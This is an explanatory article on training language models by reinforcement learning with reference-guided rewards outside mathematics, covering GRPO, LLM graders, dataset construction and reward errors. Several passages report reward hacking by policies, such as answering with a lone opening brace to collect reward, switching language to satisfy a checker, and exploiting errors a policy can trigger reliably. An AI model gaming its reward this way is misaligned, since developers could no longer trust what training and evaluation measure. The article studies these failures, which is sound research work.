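# Reference-guided rewards beyond mathematics: training language models on free-form answers in medicine, science and other fields

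## How a reference answer becomes a reward

Reference-guided reward is a method of training a language model by reinforcement learning on questions that have a known answer but no simple program to check responses against it. A second language model compares the first model's response with the known answer, and the result determines the reward. The method grew out of work on mathematics, where short programs checked the answers. Since about 2025, researchers have applied it to medicine, chemistry, economics, law and dozens of other exam subjects.

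A language model acquires most of its knowledge by predicting the next word across a huge body of text. In reinforcement learning, which comes afterwards, the model writes its own answers to a set of questions, each answer receives a number called the reward, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. When the reward comes from a check against something fixed, such as an answer key or a set of software tests, the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, traces the name to a training recipe called Tülu 3. Part of the method's appeal is that the data are easy to collect, because each question needs only a final answer, not a worked solution for the model to copy.

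### The training loop

*General-Reasoner* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2025), for example, includes a school physics problem about how much work it takes to push a 1 kg box 1 metre along a surface with a coefficient of friction of 0.5. The dataset stores the question with a reference answer, 4.9 joules, which is treated as correct during training.

The model in training, which the literature calls the policy, receives only the question. It writes several answers, typically four to 64. Because it picks each word partly at random, the answers differ in their reasoning and often in their conclusion. Software then extracts the final answer from each response and compares it with the reference. A match usually gets a reward of 1 and a mismatch 0. The training algorithm adjusts the policy to make higher-reward responses more likely and the others less likely, and the process repeats with the next batch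 of questions.

The reward depends only on the final answer, so a response that reaches 4.9 J through two mistakes that cancel out gets the same reward as a sound derivation.

Many of these projects use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, PPO, needed an extra network, about as large as the policy, to estimate how well an answer ought to do. GRPO does without that network and uses the other answers to the same question as the yardstick. Each answer receives an advantage:

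advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes every word of the response more likely, and a negative one makes every word less likely. Two mechanisms keep training stable. One caps how much a single update can gain from changing a word's probability, and the other penalises the policy for moving far from a saved earlier copy of itself. When the subject changes from algebra to pharmacology, the step that turns an answer into a reward changes, but the rest of the process can stay the same.

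### Why mathematics came first

In mathematics, a rule-based checker can compare the model's answer with the reference. This is a program that applies fixed rules to test whether two answers are identical text, equal numbers or equivalent algebraic expressions. The dataset behind *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (2021) made this easy by putting every final answer inside a LaTeX command that draws a box around it, so that a program can find it. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on the reasoning model that made the approach popular, describes the same method for maths problems and the use of a compiler to check code. Its developers kept learned reward models out of this part of the training because they had seen such models lead to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward by exploiting errors in the reward, without getting better at the task.

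Mathematics also has many questions with suitably short reference answers, drawn from competitions and exams. *Crossing the Reward Bridge* (Su, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average reference is one word long in GSM8K, a set of school word problems, and 1.3 words long in MATH.

Even here the checkers make mistakes, nearly all of them false negatives (correct answers rejected) rather than false positives (wrong answers accepted). *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives a typical example, in which the checker rejected 0.028672 although the reference, 448/15625, is the same number. Across 500 problems, that checker rejected 52 correct answers and accepted no wrong ones. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used checkers and found that more than 99% of the answers they accepted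 were right. But on the hardest of four maths datasets, one of them recognised only 78% of the correct answers, missing equivalent pairs like π/4 and 45°. The checkers also did worse on the output of stronger models, which is a drawback when they are used to train models to become stronger.

One way to cope has been to choose problems whose answers the checker can handle. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) points out that the benchmark FrontierMath accepts only numerical answers and objects that a particular algebra library can represent. *TinyV* (2025) notes that developers often leave problems out of training data if their answers contain ordinary language or complicated notation.

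### Where fixed rules fail

Outside mathematics, that kind of selection would discard much of the subject. In Ma and colleagues' box problem, the policy answered "4.9 N·m". This is right, since a newton-metre of work is a joule, but the rule-based checker marked it wrong. In a chemistry example from the same paper, the reference gives two partial pressures as "30.0 torr, 26.3 torr". The checker also rejected the policy's answer to this problem, which was a full sentence that named each substance and gave the second figure as 26.32.

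These errors are common. Ma and colleagues took 50,000 answers that Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had judged correct and found that a rule-based checker agreed on 22.2% of them, while a small language model they had trained for the purpose agreed on 78.7%. The second figure somewhat overstates their model's accuracy, since the model had learned from Gemini's verdicts. The evidence that the rules are weak is stronger, because a second study found the same problem using a different judge. Huang and colleagues sampled from the same collection of web questions, used GPT-4o to decide which answers were correct, and found that the three checkers recognised between 35% and 58% of the correct ones.

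Many exam questions lack a single numerical answer that rules can verify. In an earlier version of their paper, from 2025, Su and colleagues found that 60.3% of mathematics questions had such an answer, compared with 45.4% of questions across a mixture of college subjects. References in the mixed set are only about four words long, but even a short answer can be worded in too many ways for a list of string rules to cover. For example, one philosophy question asks what is wrong with Laozi's claim that the sage knows the world without leaving home, and the reference is "denies the decisive role of practice in understanding".

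Answers can be hard to check in mathematics too. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) reports that the choice of checker hardly mattered on competition problems with numerical answers, but mattered a great deal when the answers were more complex mathematical objects.

### Graders with a reference, without one, and with a rubric

The remedy is to replace the rules with a grader, a language model that receives the question, the reference and the policy's answer and returns a verdict on whether the two answers agree. Papers also call it a verifier or a judge. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) writes this as v = LLM(q, r, c), where v is the verdict, q the question, r the reference and c the candidate answer. A competent grader passes "4.9 N·m" because it can convert the unit.

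The grader's verdict can become either a binary or a soft reward. A binary reward is 1 if the grader marks the answer correct and 0 if not. A soft reward lies between 0 and 1 and reflects the probability the grader assigned to the verdict "correct", so a doubtful match gets partial credit.

Grading with a reference is a different task from grading without one, though the same model can do both. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes both. DeepSeek used rules wherever they could validate an answer. If the question had a free-form reference, meaning one in ordinary wording, a model checked whether the response matched it. For creative writing and other tasks with no definite answer, the model scored the response from the question alone. A grader with a reference only has to recognise a good answer, rather than determine what one would be. A model that could never have solved the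 box problem may still correctly identify a joule as a newton-metre. Su and colleagues justify the whole approach this way, arguing that judging without a reference is as hard as finding the first mistake in a piece of reasoning, and that comparing two answers is usually easier.

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria written for one question, and the grader decides whether the response meets each one. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) defines the reward as the weight the response has earned divided by the total weight. A response also earns weight by avoiding listed faults. If a medical question has three criteria weighted 5, 3 and 2, and the response meets the first and the last, the reward is 0.7. Rubrics suit long answers with several parts. They are often based on reference answers. For *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language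 model turned each reference answer to a set of medical and scientific questions into 7 to 20 criteria. During training, though, the grader checks the response against the criteria rather than the reference, and a response can meet every criterion while saying something false that none of them mentions.

Graders also make errors. On the 500 maths problems where the rule-based checker had accepted no wrong answers, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* reports 168 false positives and 81 false negatives from a language model. In one case the model accepted a malformed response that had miscopied the problem. Other graders do far better, but Gupta and Joshi find the same pattern across the literature. Rules that match answers mostly err by rejecting right answers, and language models mostly err by accepting wrong ones. There are exceptions, such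 as one reward model that accepted 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of right ones.

### What one wrong verdict does

A single error affects the policy through the GRPO formula. Suppose the policy answers the box problem eight times. One response ends in "4.9 J", one in "4.9 N·m", and the other six are wrong. A perfect grader accepts the first two, so the group average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or 0.433. Each accepted answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = +1.73, and each rejected answer has (0 − 0.25) ÷ 0.433 = −0.58.

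When rewards are 0 or 1, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Mroueh, 2025) reduces this to a rule that needs only p, the share of answers accepted. An accepted answer gets +√((1−p)/p) and a rejected one gets −√(p/(1−p)). The table applies this rule to the same eight answers under three sets of verdicts.

| Verdicts | Share accepted | "4.9 J" | "4.9 N·m" | The six wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
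| No errors | 2 of 8 | +1.73 | +1.73 | −0.58 each |
| One false negative: "4.9 N·m" rejected | 1 of 8 | +2.65 | −0.38 | −0.38 each |
| One false positive: a wrong answer accepted | 3 of 8 | +1.29 | +1.29 | +1.29 for one, −0.77 for the other five |

The false negative lowers the advantage of the correct answer in newton-metres from +1.73 to −0.38, so training now discourages it exactly as much as the six wrong answers. Training also reinforces the answer in joules more strongly than before, although its physics is no better. The policy therefore learns partly to copy the reference's choice of unit. Gupta and Joshi cite a similar case, in which a checker rejected answers in English and the policy began answering in Chinese.

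If "4.9 N·m" had been the only correct answer of the eight, rejecting it would have left every reward at 0. GRPO relies on reward differences within a group, so the model would have learned nothing from the question. Hard questions are most at risk because their groups more often contain only one correct answer.

The false positive can be worse over time, though it looks milder in the table. Training reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as each of the two right ones. Mroueh proves that, under idealised conditions, GRPO raises the policy's success rate above its starting value. Gupta and Joshi observe that the proof holds for any reward of 0 or 1, so "success" means whatever the checker accepts. Random errors mostly weaken the learning signal and slow training. But training will reinforce an error that the policy can trigger reliably, say with a certain opening phrase, and several runs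 with such errors have collapsed.

### What has to hold for the method to work

All of this assumes that the reference determines what counts as correct, which may often not be true outside mathematics. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) varied what a judge could see and found that a reference answer helped on questions with a single right answer. On news summaries, where many different texts would be acceptable, a judge given only a reference summary was no better at spotting errors than a judge given neither the reference nor the article. These judges were evaluating text, not training a policy, but in training a misleading reference would directly affect the reward. A diagnosis may have a single right answer, but a treatment plan or a legal argument may be more like a summary, with many acceptable versions.

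It is also unclear which subjects leave the most room for reward hacking. In one of the maths runs by Huang and colleagues, the policy learned to collect reward by answering with a single opening brace. Graders in medicine or law might be easier or harder to fool than that one. The evidence is lopsided because most of the 46 training studies that Gupta and Joshi reviewed used mathematical tasks, and 44 of them trained a model from Alibaba's Qwen family.

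A policy can improve on the questions it is trained on without improving at much else. Ma and colleagues point to s1, a model tuned for mathematical reasoning, whose maths scores rose while its results on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic subjects, fell by 4 to 6%. Do gains from training on medical or economics questions carry over to other questions, subjects and kinds of task?

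## Building gradable questions outside mathematics

Training a model on law or biology takes many thousands of questions, each with a reference answer short and definite enough for a grader to compare with the model's answer. Few subjects other than mathematics have a ready supply, so researchers have had to make one. Su and colleagues adapted a bank of Chinese exam questions called ExamQA. Ma and colleagues filtered questions from the web to make WebInstruct-verified. Yuan, Yu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 2.8 million new questions for *NaturalReasoning*.

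### Deleting the options from exam questions

ExamQA was originally built to improve reading comprehension. Yu, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Teaching Machines to Read and Comprehend with Large-Scale Multi-Subject Question-Answering Data*, collected 638,436 multiple-choice questions from freely accessible Chinese exams and mock exams. They kept only questions with a single correct option. They searched the exam titles for subject names and found at least 48 of the 62 top-level subjects in a national classification. Only a quarter of the titles name a subject, so the real coverage is probably wider.

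Su and colleagues made these questions free-form by deleting the wrong options and keeping the right one as the reference. GPT-4o-mini then translated everything into English. A model classified 84% of 6,000 test questions by subject. Of those, 9.9% are basic medicine, 9.2% law, 6.7% economics and only 4.6% mathematics.

Some multiple-choice questions still have a clear answer when their options are removed. One example from Yu and colleagues asks which variable transmits monetary policy according to Milton Friedman, and an economist would say the money supply with or without the options. Another example does need its options. It is about black-box testing, which checks software without looking at the code. The question reads "black box testing cannot find", and the options are terminal errors, communication errors, interface errors and code redundancy, of which only the last is correct.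 Without the options, "unused variables" or "misleading comments" would be just as true, but a strict grader would give them a reward of 0 because neither matches the reference.

The free-form questions in Su and colleagues' appendix have similar problems:

- An activity in which students "bomb" each other with compliments "belongs to". The reference is "Self-awareness guidance", a category from a scheme that the question never mentions.
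- Another question asks which physiological processes can occur in two types of wheat cell under light. The reference is "Production of ATP and [H]", but both types of cell also make proteins.
- A civil engineering question asks for a retaining wall's safety factors against sliding and tipping. It gives the weight of the soil per cubic metre but not the weight of the wall. Assuming 24 kilonewtons per cubic metre, a normal figure for concrete, gives the reference's sliding factor of 2.67. An exam candidate could have tried that figure and looked for the result among the options. The policy has to guess.

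Deleting the options can also make a question too easy. A programming question from the original set asks for the value of an expression, and its options include both "6" and "6.000000". Only "6.000000" is correct, because the question tests whether the student knows that the result is a floating-point number. A grader given only the reference answer would probably accept "6".

Su and colleagues describe no check for questions that stop making sense without their options, so nobody knows how common they are in ExamQA. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) reports measurements for two English benchmarks. DeepSeek-V3 rated whether each of the 12,000 questions in MMLU-Pro could be answered without its options, and 5,500 passed. Two annotators then examined 800 of these and agreed that 493 were specific enough and had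 a single correct answer. At these rates, about three in ten MMLU-Pro questions would pass both steps. This may underestimate the share of usable questions, since the model's pass mark was a strict 8 out of 10. The annotators also accepted 126 of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond, which a model had not screened beforehand.

ExamQA could be better or worse than this. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a fairly large model, answers only 22.6% of its free-form test questions correctly. Su and colleagues take such scores as a sign that the questions are challenging, but scores would also be low if many of the questions had several defensible answers.

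### Keeping the questions a model sometimes solves

WebInstruct-verified started from about 5 million items that an earlier project had collected from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and from educational websites. In that earlier set, language models had rewritten the answers, often as whole paragraphs. Ma and colleagues cut it down in four steps:

1. They went back to the original web pages to recover the human-written answers. This removed questions with no clear answer on the page, and those whose answers were behind a membership wall or hard to reach automatically.
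2. Gemini 1.5 Pro picked out the questions with "clearly verifiable short answers", which left about 1 million.
3. Gemini 2.0 Flash labelled each question by subject, difficulty and type of answer. Ma and colleagues then dropped mathematics below university level, because there was too much of it.
4. Gemini 2.0 Flash attempted each question eight times. Ma and colleagues dropped the questions it always got right, as too easy, and those it always got wrong, as probably "ambiguous or noisy". About 230,000 were left.

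The eight attempts work as a filter on difficulty. If the model has a probability p of matching the reference on each attempt, the question survives with probability

1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸

A question the model gets right half the time is almost certain to stay. One it gets right 5% of the time has a 34% chance of staying, and one it gets right 1% of the time has an 8% chance.

Question format also matters because WebInstruct-verified still contains multiple-choice questions. A model that guesses at random among four options will pick the correct one at least once in eight attempts about 90% of the time. Filtering therefore usually keeps a multiple-choice question that is far beyond the model's ability but removes an equally hard free-form question.

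### Letting a model write the questions

NaturalReasoning used no human annotation. Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, scored documents from two public collections of web text for complexity, correctness and depth of reasoning. It then used the best ones to write self-contained exam questions, which did not have to appear in the documents. If a document contained a correct solution, the model also wrote a reference answer based on it, which it did for 82% of the questions.

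In the whole set, 50.9% of questions have a reference of ten words or more, 20.0% have a reference of two to nine words, and 10.7% have a one-word reference. Yuan and colleagues describe the long references as typically short summaries of the source document or "useful clues to answer the question". A clue is a weak basis for a reward, since a response can be correct without mentioning it.

Short references cause a different problem when the question asks for a long answer. One question describes a company that inflates its accounts to secure a loan. It asks whether this is blatant fraud and requests a discussion of the technical and ethical implications. The reference is a single word, which covers the verdict but not the discussion.

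| | ExamQA, free-form version | WebInstruct-verified | NaturalReasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 638,000 | About 230,000 | 2.8 million, 82% with a reference |
| Source | Chinese exams and mock exams | Stack Exchange and educational websites | General and mathematical web text |
| Author of the reference | Examiners, then machine translation | People posting on the source page | Llama 3.3 70B, working from a document |
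| Length of the reference | About four words | Short: numbers, expressions, option letters, brief phrases | Ten words or more in 62% of references |
| Subjects | At least 48, led by medicine and law | Mathematics, physics, chemistry, finance, some humanities and social science | Mathematics, with more physics, computing and social science than the original WebInstruct |

Some later projects combine these sets. *Who Teaches Which Token?* (2026), for instance, draws on a mixture that contains both WebInstruct-verified and NaturalReasoning, so its graders receive some references that are a single number and others that paraphrase part of a web page.

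### Which questions disappear

Taking questions from textbooks can favor mathematics even before anyone applies a filter. *MegaScience* (Fan, Wang and Liu, 2025) used a model to search about 12,800 university textbooks for questions that came with answers. The model found them in more than 60% of the passages from mathematics books and in fewer than 10% of those from other subjects. The finished set of 652,000 questions is 65% mathematics and 0.2% economics. The collection had far fewer economics books than mathematics books to begin with, and the low yield made the imbalance worse. Textbooks in most fields contain more explanation and argument than problems with printed solutions.

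ExamQA is well balanced across subjects, but it covers only the parts of each subject that examiners could test with multiple-choice questions. It never included essay questions or case analyses. Its law questions therefore each have a single correct option, which is unlike much of what lawyers do.

Requiring a short verifiable answer has a similar effect on web questions. One question in NaturalReasoning is about how practical it would be for a customer outside the United States to sue a Californian company over an app that cost under $200 and does not work. A good answer would be a page of advice, because it depends on small-claims rules, consumer law in the customer's own country and whether the purchase went through an app store. Ma and colleagues' second step is designed to reject questions like this, but a question about the limit for small claims in California would probably pass.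 Chandak and colleagues saw the same tendency when they looked for questions that work without answer options. Engineering, mathematics, physics and chemistry did best because their answers are more often numbers.

As a result, the "economics" or "law" questions in a training set can be mainly calculations and definitions. Even NaturalReasoning, the most open-ended of the three sets, has some of this bias. The prompt for Llama specified that each question should have a correct answer and be free of "ambiguity or subjectiveness".

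Dropping the questions that a model never solves also fails to separate bad questions from hard ones. Eight failed attempts look the same whether the question is garbled, the reference is wrong, or the question is hard. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which trained a model on science and engineering problems, found that some of the original answer keys were wrong or inconsistent, so it accepted a question only when a strong model's solution matched the key. About 80% matched on the first attempt and another 8% within four more. The remaining 12% must include both bad keys and problems that were too hard for the model, in unknown proportions.

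Losing the hard questions matters because a stronger policy could learn the most from them. Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is now far weaker than the best models, set the upper limit of difficulty for WebInstruct-verified.

Dropping the questions that a model always solves saves training time, but it also raises the share of wrong references among the questions that remain. When eight independent attempts all match the reference, the reference is very likely right, so this filter removes many of the most trustworthy references.

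Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Data and Reward Design for Scientific Reasoning in Large Language Models*, instead kept the questions that a model never solved, which preserves hard questions but also bad ones. They merged WebInstruct-verified, NaturalReasoning and two other sets, removed empty or malformed references, and checked duplicate questions whose references conflicted. The model then attempted each question eight times, and they dropped the 413,000 it always solved, which left about 1 million. Training starts with questions solved six or seven times out of eight and adds harder ones as the policy masters those. The never-solved questions come last, if the policy reaches them.

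Chen and colleagues also kept 545,000 open-ended questions and had a model write a rubric for each. They discarded open-ended mathematics questions because most were proofs and led to overlong responses.

Filtering by difficulty may not remove much noise. Fan and colleagues scored a small model's answers to the NaturalReasoning questions from 0 to 10, then dropped questions that averaged below 1 as potentially noisy and those above 9 as too easy. Training on the remaining 436,000 questions gave an average benchmark score of 57.2, against 57.4 for a random selection of the same size. But the same filter helped on another dataset. In both tests, the models learned to imitate worked solutions, so a wrong reference answer would have done less damage than if it had been used to compute rewards.

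### How reliable the references are

None of the papers that introduced these three sets reports a human count of wrong references. They offer indirect evidence instead.

For ExamQA, Su and colleagues rely on experts having written the answers for exams. They also had GPT-4o-mini translate 5,000 questions and answers back into Chinese. The results had an average similarity to the originals of 0.956, where 1 means identical. This suggests that the translation kept the general meaning, but the check can't detect answers that were wrong in the original. The retaining-wall question may have such an answer. By the standard formulas, a wall with the given dimensions and a sliding factor of 2.67 would have a tipping factor above 8, but the reference answer gives 1.73.

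In WebInstruct-verified, the eight attempts are the main check on the references. They catch a wrong reference only if the model never reproduces the error. Going back to the original pages should also have helped, but Fan and colleagues warn that AI-generated text now saturates the web, so an answer on a web page may not have a human author.

The evidence on NaturalReasoning is more worrying. Yuan and colleagues report that 98% of its questions are of high quality, but Llama 3.3 70B both wrote and rated the questions, and the rating didn't cover the references. Separately, they compared Llama's own responses with the references for 12,349 science questions and kept the 7,646 (62%) that agreed. The references for the other 38% were not necessarily wrong, because Llama could have been wrong instead, and the comparison also considered the quality of the reasoning. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge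 that the references "may contain some noise", but argue that they are still useful because a model trained on the responses that agreed did slightly better than one trained on all of them. The gain on the 198 questions of GPQA-Diamond was a third of a percentage point, which is less than one question.

Su and colleagues print four sample questions from NaturalReasoning, and only one has a reference that is both correct and complete. That reference gives 6 as the largest order of an element in the permutation group S₅. Another question asks for a detailed analysis of sunlight, entropy and the emergence of complex life, but its reference is one sentence about sunlight. A third asks for a proof of an identity, but its reference only restates the identity, so a grader that compares conclusions would accept any attempted proof, even an invalid one.

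The remaining sample asks for the second derivative of 2x³e⁴ˣ. The reference answer, 6x²e⁴ˣ + 8x³e⁴ˣ + 24x³e⁴ˣ + 32x⁴e⁴ˣ, is wrong. The correct answer is (12x + 48x² + 32x³)e⁴ˣ. A policy that solved this problem correctly would get no reward from an accurate grader. Four samples are too few to estimate an error rate. A computer algebra system could have caught this mistake, but a wrong reference in law or psychology would be much harder to find.

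## Graders that compare free-form answers with a reference

The main choice in building a grader is whether it should reason before giving a verdict. Su and colleagues have the grader give its verdict immediately and use its confidence as the reward, while Ma and colleagues have it write out its reasoning before it gives a yes or no.

Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Verifiers*, had already tried both approaches on mathematics and word puzzles. They asked a language model whether a solution was correct and used the probability of the word "Yes" as the solution's score. Their graders had no reference answer, and they used the scores to pick the best of several solutions, not to train a policy. One wrong solution overlooked the word "each" in a problem about two streaming services that cost $10 a month each. A conventional scoring model gave it 0.999 out of 1, while a grader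 that checked it step by step found the mistake and gave it 0.0015. Comparing an answer with a reference is easier than judging it without one, so it is less clear that the grader needs to reason.

### A reward read from the grader's probabilities

Before a language model writes a word, it assigns a probability to every word that could come next. Su and colleagues ask the grader for a single symbol, 1 for a match or 0 for a mismatch. For a binary reward, they let the grader pick one. For a soft reward, they read off the two probabilities and calculate

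r = p(1) ÷ (p(0) + p(1))

Suppose the grader gives "1" a probability of 0.56 and "0" a probability of 0.24, with the remaining 0.20 spread over irrelevant words. The reward is 0.56 ÷ (0.56 + 0.24), or 0.7.

The grader receives the question, the reference and only the last line of the response, where the policy has to state its conclusion. Grading therefore takes little compute, but a policy that gives the right answer and then adds a closing remark on a new line gets no credit. The grader is also instructed to reject any unclear, incomplete or ambiguous answer.

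A large model makes a good grader but a slow one, since it has to judge every response in the training run. Su and colleagues therefore trained a small model to imitate a large one:

1. They ran reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, using 40,000 ExamQA questions and four answers to each. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, about ten times larger, acted as the grader.
2. They saved all 160,000 answers with the large model's verdicts.
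3. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to predict those verdicts, and left the 40,000 questions out of all later runs.

None of the labels came from humans. The policy was improving while it wrote the answers, so they range from poor to good and include formatting mistakes that occur in practice. Every label was yes or no, but the small grader outputs a probability, which can serve as a soft reward.

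Soft rewards change which questions the policy can learn from. With binary rewards, GRPO learns nothing from a group of eight wrong answers, but with soft rewards seven of them might score 0.01 and the eighth 0.05. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which is tiny here, so the eighth answer gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38. These are the same values that a single correct answer among eight would produce under binary rewards. If the eighth answer was nearly right, the policy gets useful guidance on a question it can't yet solve, but if the grader's scores differed only by chance, training reinforces that difference as strongly as it would reinforce a correct answer.

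### A grader that reasons before its verdict

Ma and colleagues built their grader from a maths model with 1.5 billion parameters. They trained it on answers that Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote when they filtered their dataset, along with Gemini's verdicts. The grader receives the question, the reference and a short final answer that software extracts from the response. It writes out its reasoning and ends with true or false.

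The reward also depends on format and length:

- If the software can't find a final answer, the reward is −0.5. An unreadable response is therefore worse than a wrong one, which gets 0.
- If the grader accepts the answer, the reward starts at 1. It loses 0.05 for every unit by which the answer's length differs from the reference's, up to a maximum of 0.5.

The length rule is meant to discourage overlong answers, but it also lowers the reward for good ones. In the chemistry example, the grader accepts the policy's 17-word sentence, but the sentence is so much longer than the reference that it loses the full 0.5. Suppose that in a group of eight, one answer matches the reference's length and scores 1, the sentence scores 0.5, and the other six are wrong and score 0. The advantages are +2.33, +0.90 and −0.54 respectively, so training reinforces the sentence less than half as strongly as the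 terse answer. In a group where all eight answers are right, the longest ones get negative advantages and become less likely. The penalty therefore restores some of the sensitivity to wording that made rule-based checkers unsuitable.

### Results on ExamQA

Su and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 ExamQA questions with each type of reward and tested it on 6,000 others. Before this training, the model got 15.0% right. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate given answers, raised this to 23.1%.

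For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO, REINFORCE and RLOO. REINFORCE weights each answer by its reward, and RLOO first subtracts the average reward of the other answers to the same question. The table shows the percentage of test questions answered correctly.

| Reward | REINFORCE | RLOO | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker (exact match) | 24.2 | 26.3 | 22.6 |
| 72B grader, binary | 26.6 | 28.4 | 25.5 |
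| 72B grader, soft | 30.3 | 30.6 | 27.0 |
| Trained 7B grader, binary | 27.3 | 28.1 | 25.0 |
| Trained 7B grader, soft | 31.2 | 30.0 | 30.3 |

Rule-based rewards did little better than supervised fine-tuning, and with GRPO they did slightly worse. The small trained grader with soft rewards gave the best result, 31.2%, which was 7.0 points higher than the rules under REINFORCE. Of those points, 3.1 came from replacing the rules with a grader and 3.9 from replacing binary rewards with soft ones.

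Soft rewards beat binary ones in all six comparisons, by between 1.5 and 5.3 points. In a parallel experiment on school mathematics, they were always within 0.8 points of binary rewards and slightly behind in five cases out of six. Su and colleagues argue that partial credit helps most where correctness is a matter of degree, as it often is in the social sciences and humanities. The difficulty of the questions could also explain the difference. The untrained model solved 43% of the maths problems but only 15% of the ExamQA questions, so many more ExamQA groups would have contained no correct answer, and a model trained with binary rewards learns nothing from such groups.

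Su and colleagues emphasise that their 7B policy beat Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which scored 22.6%. The comparison favours the 7B model because the larger one had no training on ExamQA. Supervised fine-tuning alone raised the smaller model's score above 22.6%, which suggests that part of the gain comes from learning what these exams require.

The gap between graders and rules widened with more data. Su and colleagues varied the number of training questions from 20,000 to 100,000. Accuracy with the trained grader rose steadily from 30.8% to 35.0%. With rule-based rewards, it fell with each increase in data, from 26.2% to 16.9%, which is barely above the untrained model. Su and colleagues attribute the fall to rigid rules but do not show what the policy had learned to do. Exact matching may have rewarded only brief, conventional phrases, so that the policy gradually shifted from reasoning to guessing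 such phrases. A more forgiving checker may not have this effect. When Ma and colleagues trained with a rule-based checker on their own questions, performance stopped improving after about 60 steps but did not decline.

The small grader also worked on longer references than those it was trained on. Su and colleagues used it to train policies on NaturalReasoning and the original WebInstruct, and these policies scored 7.6 to 16.2 points higher than those trained with rules.

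### The teacher also marked the test

All these scores share a weakness, because Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct both marked the test answers and influenced the rewards. The 7B grader had learned to imitate the 72B model's verdicts, and in the runs with the 72B grader, that model supplied the rewards directly. If it wrongly accepts a certain kind of vague answer, a policy that learns to write such answers gains both a higher reward and a higher test score. A policy trained with exact matching would not be rewarded for such answers.

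Su and colleagues compared the model's verdicts with human labels on 500 test answers. The two agreed on 92.9%. They also report Cohen's kappa, a measure that corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Here κ was 0.827, and by a common convention anything above 0.81 counts as almost perfect agreement. GPT-4o did about equally well, with a κ of 0.834.

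| Field | Answers | Agreement with humans | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 21 | 99.0% | 0.978 |
| STEM | 163 | 94.2% | 0.868 |
| Social sciences | 129 | 93.7% | 0.850 |
| Unclassified | 89 | 91.8% | 0.753 |
| Applied sciences, including medicine | 98 | 89.1% | 0.726 |

This check shows that a large model can usually tell whether an answer matches a reference of about four words. The evidence is weaker for medicine, the most common subject in the test set, because it belongs to the field with the lowest agreement. Agreement was highest in the humanities, but that figure is based on only 21 answers.

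The check against 500 human labels does not show that the comparison between policies is fair. An error rate of 7.1% on 6,000 test questions is about 426 wrong verdicts, and a 7.0-point lead is 420 questions. If the errors affect all policies equally, they mostly cancel out and the lead is real, but if they favour policies trained on the same model's verdicts, they could account for a good part of it. Su and colleagues do not break the human labels down by policy or say how many of the errors were false positives, so we can't tell which is the case. We also can't use the labels to find wrong references, because the annotators answered the same question as the grader.

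Su and colleagues also tested the RLOO-trained policies on other benchmarks, which provides some independent evidence. The 7B grader's lead was 3.7 points on ExamQA (30.0% against 26.3%), but it averaged 1.0 point on five external mathematics sets and 2.3 points on three general sets. The general sets are multiple-choice, so marking them requires much less judgment. The grader's advantage therefore seems real but smaller than the ExamQA results suggest. Some of the drop would be normal for any policy tested on unfamiliar questions.

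Using different models for training rewards and for evaluation would have avoided the problem. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, a study of rubric grading without reference answers. They trained policies with a range of cheaper graders and scored the results with three models from different companies, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. None of the three had supplied training rewards, so a policy can't have learned directly to exploit their preferences, though the three could still share some biases.

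### General-Reasoner's results

Ma and colleagues also separated the two roles. They used Gemini to teach their grader and GPT-4o to check the answers to the mathematics problems. Most of their general benchmarks are multiple-choice. They trained four Qwen models, and the table shows the results for the smallest, Qwen3-4B. The table also includes a shorter, 120-step experiment that compared their grader with a rule-based checker under identical conditions, and the scores of Alibaba's own post-trained version of the same model.

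| Benchmark | Untrained | Rules, 120 steps | Grader, 120 steps | Grader, full run | Alibaba's version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 51.6 | 58.1 | 60.1 | 62.8 | 61.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 26.3 | 37.9 | 39.4 | 42.9 | 41.7 |
| SuperGPQA | 25.4 | 30.1 | 30.5 | 32.5 | 32.1 |
| Mathematics, average | 40.3 | 50.0 | 50.4 | 53.4 | 54.2 |
| TheoremQA | 34.8 | | | 48.3 | 42.0 |
| BBEH | 8.1 | | | 12.2 | 14.9 |

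Like MMLU-Pro, SuperGPQA covers many academic subjects. TheoremQA tests the use of theorems in science and finance, and BBEH is a set of difficult reasoning puzzles. Training improved every score. The larger models also improved, with MMLU-Pro scores rising from 47.7 to 58.9 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 53.3 to 66.6 for Qwen2.5-14B and from 64.2 to 70.3 for Qwen3-14B.

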